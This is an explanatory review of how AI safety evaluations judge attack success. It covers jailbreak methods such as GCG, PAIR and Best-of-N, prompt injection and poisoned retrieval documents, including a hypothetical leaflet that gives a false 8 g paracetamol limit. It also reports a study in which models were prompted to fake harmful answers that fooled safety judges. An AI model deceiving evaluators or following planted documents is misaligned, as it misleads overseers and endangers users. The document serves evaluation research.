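An agent that refused every request would have a perfect targeted ASR of 0, but its low benign utility would show that it was useless. An agent can also have a low ASR because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even after accepting them. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, a low ASR is not evidence that it can resist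 the attack.

State checks detect only the outcomes that a programmer has specified. A security function that looks for an email to one address will miss a leak to another. Some attacks don't change the state at all. For example, a planted leaflet might cause an agent to tell a patient that 8 g is safe. A tester could check the agent's answer for a known correct figure, but open-ended answers need a person or an LLM judge.

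When a tester has no suitable state check, an LLM judge can also examine a log of the agent's actions. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with people on 100 execution traces and found 96% agreement. In all four errors, the judge counted a failed attack as a success.

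## How far do automated verdicts of attack success agree with people?

Several papers report that their automated judge of attack success agreed with people on more than 90% of responses, while one large study found that judges' accuracy against human labels was close to chance. Both findings can be correct, because researchers tested the judges on different responses and with different questions.

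### Where the definition of harm comes from

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the scoring model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches.

The working definition of success is therefore often contained in the scorer. Classifiers appeared in 39 papers, LLM judges in 35 and refusal phrases in 14, and many papers used more than one. One judge is simply prompted to rate harm from 1 to 5. A reader has to study the prompt or the classifier's training categories to find out what such a paper counted as a success. The review covers papers at major conferences up to June 2025, so the proportions may differ in company reports and preprints.

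### Eight scorers on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured how much the scorer matters by applying different scorers to the same responses. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to two small Llama models under two attacks. GCG adds a string of characters found by automated search. Refusal-direction ablation alters the model internally so that it stops refusing. The annotator mentioned earlier labelled only the 1,040 GCG responses and marked 48 of them as successes.

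The table compares eight scorers with those labels. The ASRs and precisions follow from the published counts.

| Scorer | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | ASR | Judge precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
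| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.8% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The range is wider for each model separately, from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight scorers agreed on most responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. The other 112 responses included 39 of the 48 successes, so the scorers disagreed mainly about the responses that determine the ASR.

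Some of the disagreement comes from different criteria. When a request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. OpenAI's classifier has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to detect toxic language. It flagged three responses and missed all 48 successes, because harmful instructions rarely contain toxic wording.

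Other disagreements are errors under any reasonable definition of a successful attack. OpenAI's classifier, which receives the response without the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

The results also depend on the cutoff that turns a rating into a verdict. On the 1-to-5 scale, counting ratings of 3 and above as success gives an ASR of 4.6% and a kappa of 0.65. Counting only the maximum rating, as some papers do, would lower the ASR to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31. On the 0-to-10 scale, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% when the cutoff changed, because that judge gave mostly very high or very low scores.

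These differences can reverse a comparison between models. Under GCG, the annotator found similar ASRs for Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's classifier rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly ones involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier counted 34 failed attacks on Llama-3 as successes, although the model had refused in 32 of them.

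The HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Six of the eight scorers put the two models within one percentage point of each other, so the reversal is a possible result of an unlucky choice of scorer, not a typical one. Large differences are safer to rely on. Every scorer ranked refusal-direction ablation far above GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

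All the human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling. This protects against adjusting the criterion to suit the results, but nobody measured how often a second person would agree with the labels. The annotator also had to judge claims about unfamiliar subjects, and someone who can tell whether code would work may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. A kappa of 0.81 therefore measures how closely a scorer matches one careful annotator applying a stated criterion.

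### Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results from a larger set of labels. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four openly available models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- the plain request, sent repeatedly;
- GCG;
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search;
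- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt;
- Best-of-N, which tries a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters.

They then compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. This was a low bar, because partial help with heavy caveats qualified and instructions did not have to work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses, and annotators they hired labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The paper gives 6,442 in one place, apparently by mistake.

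The researchers also rechecked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them. A 5% error rate in the labels could not explain a near-chance result. If a judge were right 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the annotators', it would still match about 86% of their labels.

For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

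A badly chosen cutoff could cause low accuracy even if a judge's scores were informative. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can help check for this because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. *TRUE* used it to evaluate faithfulness metrics. Here, AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

AUROC measures how often a judge scores a harmful response above a harmless one. If three harmful responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful response scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the judge-guided version of GCG to 0.64 for ordinary GCG, so no cutoff would have made it a good judge of those responses.

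These figures cover only responses that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. The researchers ran this judge on every response first, and people labelled only those above the cutoff, because Best-of-N alone can produce thousands of refusals for one request and labelling them would have used up the budget.

StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 responses, and people rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, which supports the lower figure. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms. That proportion depends on the mix of attacks and models, so it doesn't show how precise StrongREJECT is in general.

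Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the study cannot show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, or give any judge's recall over all responses. The selection also removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless responses that one judge had already wrongly marked as successes, so the near-chance accuracy applies to these hard cases.

Hard cases can still decide a published result, because testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If an attack makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the chance of at least one false alarm is

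1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An attack that only makes more attempts will then look stronger. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the five methods according to the judge, but the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five was right would be about 70%. The gain is probably smaller, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may misclassify similar ones.

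### Agreement between judges

Using several judges is an obvious remedy, and one that needs no human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests it with a concordance score. If *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the score is

S = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where a term with *p* or 1 − *p* equal to 0 counts as 0. Four judges who all agree score 1, a split of three to one scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0.

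High agreement among the four judges did not reliably mean that they were right. On several requests they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. A majority vote corrects errors only if the judges err on different responses, and these judges often failed on the same ones.

The researchers built a test set called JudgeStressTest from 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. To check that the judges tended to fail on the same responses, they left out each judge in turn and looked at the responses that the other three had all misjudged. One judge, right 54% of the time overall, was right on only 17% of these. If its errors had been unrelated to the others', its accuracy would have stayed near 54%.

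A second set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. The paper gives the average for all 100 requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption, so the improvement was 13 or 17 points. The improvement may be smaller on new responses, because the researchers chose the requests and measured the improvement on the same data. Because ReliableBench includes only requests that are easier to judge, a model could also do well on it and still be vulnerable to the kinds of request it leaves out.

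### Small audits inside attack papers

Researchers who propose an attack or a benchmark often check their judge on a sample of their own results. These audits usually find high agreement:

- *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), which tests poisoned documents, reports that 98% of 150 randomly chosen verdicts were correct.
- *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), on social media posts that bias an assistant, reports 94.2% agreement on 5,160 verdicts.
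- *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports 92% agreement for a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses, compared with 62% for a keyword rule.
- *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports 91.7% agreement on 375 responses.
- *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for models that take audio input, gives counts that amount to 90.8% agreement on 500 responses.

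Sampling error is a smaller weakness of these audits than reviewer bias, since a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may be inclined to accept it. For the 150 randomly sampled verdicts in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, the 95% interval for the judge's accuracy is about 94% to 99%. The split-image study avoided the bias by hiding the automated scores from its three annotators. It also reported the direction of the errors. Its judge counted 233 successes and people counted 240, so with 31 disagreements in all, the judge must have missed 19 successes and wrongly counted 12 failures as successes.

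The *SARSteer* judge made 43 false alarms and missed three successes. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legal. A judge with about 91% agreement can therefore have errors that nearly cancel, as in the split-image study, or consistently overestimate the ASR.

### Which responses the sample contains

Much of the gap between 98% and a coin flip comes from which responses are selected. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, and 850 are plain refusals that every judge labels correctly. If a judge is right on 55% of the other 150, its overall accuracy is about 93%. The same judge would therefore score about 93% in an audit of a random sample, but 55% in a study of only the difficult responses.

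*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows this effect within a single audit. An automated grader judged each response five times, and a person then labelled a sample without seeing the results. The person agreed with the grader's overall verdict on 79% of responses where its five verdicts were unanimous and 56% where they were split. Kappa for the split responses was 0.01. The person also found more successes than the grader. On the whole sample of 618, the grader's precision was 0.85 and its true positive rate was 0.69.

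*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) oversampled responses that scored near its judge's cutoff, which made the test harder than the small audits above. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of 250 responses, with a kappa of 0.594, which is lower than in those audits. When the researchers reweighted the results to represent all the responses, replacing the judge's labels with human ones did not reverse any of the paper's main comparisons.

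Two studies tested the HarmBench classifier on different responses, which allows a more direct check. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. On 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels 88.3% of the time, and the best scorer, JADES, matched them 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each.

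The other set contains 330 responses and no refusals, yet JADES reached 95.2% and StrongREJECT 93.0%, so removing refusals does not by itself reduce judges' accuracy to chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also kept only responses that had already triggered a judge, which is a much harsher selection. It used different target models too, which may explain part of the gap. Mu's labels may be biased, since both sets came from groups that had also designed one of the scorers. JADES came first on both sets, so its lead does not depend only on its designers' own data.

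A judge's agreement with people can also change with the target model. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that its GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges gave ASRs that differed by about 30% on the same two models. An audit on one model's responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with people about another's.

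### How common success is

When most attacks fail, simple agreement makes a judge look better at detecting successful attacks than it is. In Wan and colleagues' study, OpenAI's classifier agreed with the annotator on 92.3% of responses, but always answering "failure" would have agreed on 95.4%.

Bin Safi (2026) reports an extreme case in *The Missing Compliance Class*, in which eight language models labelled the same responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as the reference, although Bin Safi does not treat its labels as ground truth. It labelled 128 of 900 responses from one target as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliant, so the attack success rate calculated from its labels was zero. It still agreed with the reference on 78% of responses, because 644 of the 900 were refusals.

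The judge's kappa was 0.451 even though it found no successful attacks, because separating refusals from evasions raises kappa when it is calculated over four classes. With only two classes, compliance and everything else, the judge's kappa would be 0.

Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made the same kind of error, usually labelling compliant answers as evasions, especially when the attack had disguised the request as fiction or history. The instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction without giving harmful detail, and these judges seem to have applied the label to fictional answers even when they gave such detail. A 21-billion-parameter model tuned for safety did not make this error. Bin Safi did not test fine-tuned safety classifiers, so the result may not apply to the HarmBench classifier.

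Publishing the number of responses in each class would expose this failure with no extra work. A column with 180 evasions and no compliant answers should prompt someone to read the evasions. When Bin Safi asked people to label samples from two targets, they judged 27.1% and 28.2% of the responses compliant. The reference model judged 16.5% and 14.9% of the same responses compliant, so it probably undercounted successes as well.

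A scorer can also have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. In Mu's set without refusals, people counted 73 of the 330 responses as successes. One scorer, from JailbreakBench, had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it reported were wrong.

Very high success rates cause the opposite problem. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write prompt injections, and its judge counted 87% of the model's single attempts against one defence as successes. If people checked such verdicts and found most of them right, a judge that always answered "success" would also score well. Readers need the judge's false positive and false negative rates, or the full table of counts, to tell how much of a high agreement figure reflects the judge's skill.

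### How clear the question is

The judge in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* receives the question, the correct answer and the false answer the attacker wants, and decides whether the response endorses the false one. People and automated judges rarely disagree on this. Whether a fake news story could plausibly do harm is much more open to interpretation.

Agreement can differ between related tasks. In *MEMORY Wins All*, the judge agreed with reviewers on 98.5% of verdicts about advertisements but on 89.9% of those about celebrities. In 265 of the 301 corrected errors, the judge had called a neutral answer biased, often because the answer was hedged.

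People can also disagree with each other when the boundary is vague. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would write disinformation for audiences in the United States and India. It used Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, to measure agreement among two people and a GPT judge. Agreement was 0.962 for the American sample and 0.650 for the Indian one, where one person was much stricter than the other. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 on the five-point scale, with the same judge and responses, raised the Indian figure to 0.985.

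A decision made after labelling can change a rate just as much. Bin Safi had to choose how to classify answers that explained how to protect card data when the request asked for ways to steal it. Counting them as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points but hardly changed the compliance rate.

Verdicts in agent tests are often narrower because they concern events. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), programs check which tools an agent used and which emails it sent. An LLM judge answers only a yes-or-no question about one piece of text, such as the body of an email, without access to the rest of the run. *ASPI* (2026), another test of prompt injection against agents, reports a kappa of 0.905 between its judge and human labels on 200 samples, higher than the 0.775 among the human raters.

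Automated judges can agree fairly well with people even on the difficult cases in agent tests. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android apps, uses an LLM judge only for runs that a program cannot settle. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. The disagreements were mostly about whether the agent had read the injected text before it stopped, not about whether an agent that had read it went on to take a risky action.

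## Do high faithfulness and relevance scores mean that an answer is safe?

The quality scores do not measure harm, whereas an attack-success judge does, though it may do so badly. The formulas of Es and colleagues for faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance have no term for what could happen if somebody acted on the answer, and neither do the other retrieval scores.

Suppose one answer explains how to descale a kettle and another explains how to poison a neighbour. Each makes ten claims, nine of which the context supports, and the questions generated from each answer are equally close to the one its user asked. Both answers then have a faithfulness of 0.9 and the same answer relevance. Combining the scores can't distinguish the harmful answer from the harmless one, because any average, weighting or pass mark gives the same result for the same inputs.

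### Four responses to one harmful request

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the retriever returns a passage containing what the user wants. The table shows the scores the formulas would tend to give four possible responses, and the verdict an attack-success judge should reach for each.

| Response | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Undefined or 0 | 0 or low | No |
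| Refusal with safe help | Depends on whether the context supports the help | Low to middling | No |
| Compliance drawn from the context | Near 1 | High | Yes |
| Invented compliance | Near 0 | High | Yes if willingness counts, no if the content must work |

Answers that comply with a harmful request using information from the context get the best quality scores, and they are also the most likely to give the attacker something that works. Answers that comply with made-up information lose marks on faithfulness only because the context doesn't support them. The true warning about liver damage lost marks for the same reason.

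A high answer relevance score, though desirable in ordinary use, is a warning sign when a test set contains only requests that the model should refuse, because refusals rarely receive high scores.

### How the formulas treat a refusal

The faithfulness ratio is undefined for a plain refusal such as "I can't help with that" if the evaluating model finds no statements in it. If the model instead extracts the statement that the assistant cannot help with the request, faithfulness is 0/1, or 0, because no retrieved passage supports that statement.

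A refusal that also offers safe help contains more statements for the faithfulness formula to count, but the result is no easier to interpret. If the assistant declines and then gives a helpline number, that statement lowers the faithfulness score unless the retriever happened to return a passage containing the number.

The rule that gives noncommittal answers zero for answer relevance may not catch every refusal. According to the documentation for a third-party version of the Ragas metric, the score becomes 0 only if the model flags the answer as noncommittal on every attempt to infer the question. Ragas's own page on answer relevance gives the similarity formula without this rule, so a developer relying on that page would not expect a zero. The model may not flag a firm refusal, because it is not evasive in the way that "I don't know" is. The similarity would probably still be low, since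 the model would have to infer the question from a sentence that hardly mentions the subject.

Including these low scores in an average penalises safe behaviour. Suppose a developer tests two systems on 80 ordinary questions and 20 harmful ones. Both score 0.90 for faithfulness and relevance on the ordinary questions. System A refuses all the harmful questions, while System B answers them from the context and scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.90 for relevance.

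| Measure | System A (refuses) | System B (complies) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer relevance, refusals count as 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Mean faithfulness, refusals count as 0 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mean faithfulness, refusals left out | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Mean faithfulness, refusals count as 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Attack success rate on the harmful requests | 0% | 100% |

System A scores higher on faithfulness only if refusals count as 1, and under that rule a system that refused every question would get a perfect score. It is safer for the developer to report the two kinds of question separately, with quality scores and mistaken refusals for the ordinary questions and the attack success rate for the harmful ones.

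The reason for a refusal matters too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) distinguishes refusals due to unwillingness from refusals due to missing information. In one example, Phi-4 received a harmful question without any documents and refused because the subject was dangerous. When the question came with random documents about gardening, the model replied that the documents did not contain the answer. An attack-success judge would record a failed attack both times, but the second reply is no evidence that the model would refuse if the retriever found a document that did contain it. An LLM judge sorted the refusals and agreed with human annotators on 85% of responses.

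### What happens when a developer adds retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the developer chose the documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. The retriever searched about 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia and passed on the best five, and Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe responses. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also reports lower safety scores for models with access to retrieval, including Gemma models of every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

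Harmful passages explain only part of the increase. An and colleagues had two automated judges check the retrieved documents, and the judges found harmful material in 5.3% of the sets. When the set was safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of questions. These made up 81.8% of all its unsafe responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model, with unsafe responses to 0.7% of questions when the documents were safe and 6.8% when they were unsafe.

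An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers based on safe documents and found two patterns. In some answers, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for instance by turning a passage about police tracking cars with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added material from its training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The faithfulness score would fall in the second case but might stay high in the first, because the passage supports many of the facts in the answer.

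A web page can make a model more compliant with a harmful request even if the page argues against the harm. For *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harm) to 5 (enables it). They told eight open models to fetch a page and use it to answer the request, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

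| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A related page that opposes the harm | 2.25 |
| A related page that enables the harm | 2.91 |
| All related pages together | 2.66 |

With ratings of 3 or more counted as successes, related pages raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 47.1%. In one case, a model that had refused a request wrote a detailed bomb threat when it was given a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a related page activates what the model already knows about the subject. Their evidence is that the harmful details were often missing from the page and that masking words specific to the topic restored refusals.

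The increase from opposing pages was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Each rating had different pages, so differences in their length or authority may have contributed. The effect was mostly much smaller on closed models, at 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but it was 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents more closely. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions, each answerable from a particular Wikipedia article, and tested 346 of them on five small open models. Each model answered with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't include the answer, and with random documents. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts on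 95% to 96% of a sample of 100.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents included the answer, even though a correct answer taken from such a document would normally score close to 1 for faithfulness.

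The results for documents on the same topic only partly support the earlier studies. Harmfulness stayed well above the no-document level for Qwen and slightly above it for Phi-4, but the other three models returned roughly to that level or below. An and colleagues let the retriever choose the passages, and some that their judges called safe may still have contained part of an answer. That could explain some of the difference. Random documents produced the fewest harmful responses, so a long prompt alone is not enough to weaken refusals.

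A model's safety rank without retrieval also doesn't reliably predict its rank with retrieval. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents included the answer. In An and colleagues' study, Gemma-7B seemed safe with retrieval largely because it was poor at finding answers. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

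Retrieval can also make attacks less effective. An and colleagues used two automated search methods to find prompts that made Llama-3-8B comply without retrieval, and most of these prompts failed when retrieved documents were added. Searching again with the documents included worked better, but each new prompt also changed what the retriever returned, so the model then received documents that the search had not accounted for. A tester therefore has to attack the system with its retriever on, because testing the model alone can miss some weaknesses and exaggerate others.

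### Successful attacks that produce nothing useful

Factual checks are better used in red teaming to test whether a response that a judge counted as a success contains anything that works. Mei, Liu and colleagues argue that many reported jailbreaks are hallucinations (*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, 2024). The model may appear to comply but argue against the request, drift to another subject, get the facts wrong or write nonsense.

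Their evaluator, BabyBLUE, works in three stages:

1. The HarmBench classifier judges the response. If it finds a success, a language model without the usual safety restrictions reasons through the case and can overrule it.
2. Other checks test whether the text is coherent and whether it mentions the people and things named in any background material that came with the request.
3. The final checks depend on the request. BabyBLUE runs code in an isolated environment, compares chemical and biological claims with reference answers from experts, and measures the toxicity of harassing messages.

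BabyBLUE compares a model's answer with an expert's, much like a faithfulness check, but a high score here means greater danger. In one example, a model gave a temperature for a step in making a bomb. Two existing evaluators counted the response as a successful attack, but BabyBLUE rejected it because the temperature contradicted the expert's reference.

Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 responses, and the experts judged 90 to be real successes. The attack success rates below are calculated from the published counts.

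| Scorer | Successes found (of 90) | False alarms (of 110) | Judge precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 40 | 55 | 0.42 | 47.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 | 0.64 | 55.0% |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 0.86 | 39.5% |

BabyBLUE removed most of the HarmBench classifier's false alarms and lost only two of the successes the classifier had detected. Its attack success rate (ASR) is still 5.5 points below the experts' 45%, because it missed 22 successes and raised only 11 false alarms. Matching refusal phrases gives the ASR closest to 45%, but only because its many misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

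Half of the sample came from BabyBLUE's own dataset, which includes reference answers and code that the evaluator can run. When no reference exists, BabyBLUE checks a claim against information a language model learned in training, so its precision may be lower on other requests.

Models sometimes give false answers deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and explicitly let them choose whether to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with an answer that would not work. Many models preferred to pretend, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. This preference was not reliably related to a model's general ability.

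In a separate test, the researchers instructed the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. The fakes fooled all eight judges that scored them, including the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and StrongREJECT. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Both tests prompted the behaviour, the first by offering a choice and the second by direct instruction, so neither shows how often models fake answers on their own.

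Panfilov and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect the faked answers. They trained it to recognise dishonest statements and tested it on arithmetic problems rewritten around harmful topics, where anyone can verify whether the model answered wrongly. The probe worked well on larger models but poorly on small ones. On three models with 32 billion parameters, it flagged more than 99% of the faked harmful answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones.

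They then instructed Qwen3-32B to fake its answers and attacked it with an automated search, using 50 harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier scored the outputs as harmful, but the probe identified 96% of them as fakes. A tester without access to the model's activations would have reported a serious vulnerability.

### Willingness or usable harm

Mei and colleagues want evaluators to focus on malicious content that is accurate and on instructions that people could carry out, because false alarms divert researchers from real threats. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies instead equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, and that critics increasingly question this definition.

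There is a good argument for counting a model's willingness to answer a harmful question as a failure, even when the answer is wrong. A model that invents a recipe has still tried to help, and retrieval may later supply the correct information. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-7B answered about five times as many harmful questions correctly once the documents included the answer. A test that ran without retrieval and counted only usable answers would have made the model look much safer than it was in use. False instructions can also injure the person who follows them. Willingness is easier to judge than correctness, because deciding whether a synthesis would work may take a chemist.

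Usable content matters more to someone estimating how much damage a system could do. Counting willingness treats a deliberate fake as a breach even if it gives the attacker nothing. It also favours attacks that overcome refusals by making the model's answers worse, a pattern Souly and colleagues found. But usability depends partly on the attacker, since a skilled programmer could repair code that a novice would have to abandon. BabyBLUE partly allows for this. If code fails because of a syntax error, the evaluator compares it with an expert's version to decide whether it would still help.

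The two sides disagree about *s*, the true criterion a judge is supposed to approximate, so a more accurate judge would not settle the dispute. Testers can avoid choosing a side by reporting separately whether the model tried to help and whether the content was correct.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser scored accuracy and harmfulness separately, and found that accurate answers to harmful questions outnumbered the answers that the classifiers flagged. Many of the accurate but unflagged answers they read described historical events or nonviolent crimes and probably deserved a flag. In others, the model said the information was for educational purposes only and then explained the technique in detail. Checking whether content is correct can therefore uncover successful attacks that a judge missed, as well as remove false ones.

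## What do the scores miss when the retrieved documents are hostile?

Suppose someone plants a false leaflet in the hospital's collection. It copies the genuine dose passage word for word, except that it gives the daily limit as 8 g instead of 4 g. A patient asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The retriever ranks the leaflet first and the four irrelevant passages next, which pushes the genuine passage out of the top five. The assistant answers that an adult may take up to 8 g in 24 hours.

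### Scoring the planted leaflet

The leaflet supports the answer's only claim, so faithfulness is 1/1, or 1. Answer relevance doesn't depend on the figure, so it stays at 0.93, the value invented for the earlier comparison of 4 g and 8 g.

The retrieval scores look good too, since a judge would probably mark the leaflet as relevant. Context utilization, the version of context precision that relies on the system's answer, is 1 because the one useful passage comes first. It was 0.5 when the genuine passage ranked second, so the attack raised the score.

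The next table compares this answer with three others the assistant could have given from the same five passages.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An adult may take up to 8 g in 24 hours." | 1 | 0.93 | No |
| "The leaflet allows 8 g, but the usual limit is 4 g." | 0.5 | Somewhat lower | Yes |
| "An adult may take up to 4 g in 24 hours." | 0 | 0.93 | Yes |
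| "I can't confirm a safe dose." | Undefined or 0 | 0 or low | No answer |

A model that rejects the leaflet's false dose and answers from its training gets the lowest possible faithfulness score. A developer who chose between models on this score would pick the one that repeated the false dose. Rewarding models for departing from the retrieved documents would not solve the problem, because doing so on ordinary questions produces hallucinations.

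Faithfulness is evidence of truth only if the context is true, and the attack breaks that assumption. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) criticizes Ragas and another evaluation framework, ARES, for measuring whether an answer is faithful to the context but not whether anyone has tampered with the context.

*Trustworthy RAG* also tests an agent that inspects retrieved passages for signs of poisoning. The agent caught every injected instruction, but small edits to existing text, such as a swapped name, were nearly undetectable. A leaflet that differs from a genuine page by one digit contains this kind of edit.

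### Checks that would catch the wrong dose

The most direct check is still the comparison with a reference answer, here the pharmacist's 4 g.

Context recall gives a weaker signal. The pharmacist's reference contains four claims, and the leaflet supports two of them (the interval between doses and the lower dose for light adults), so context recall falls from 0.75 before the attack to 0.5. A retriever that missed a useful page could cause the same drop without an attack.

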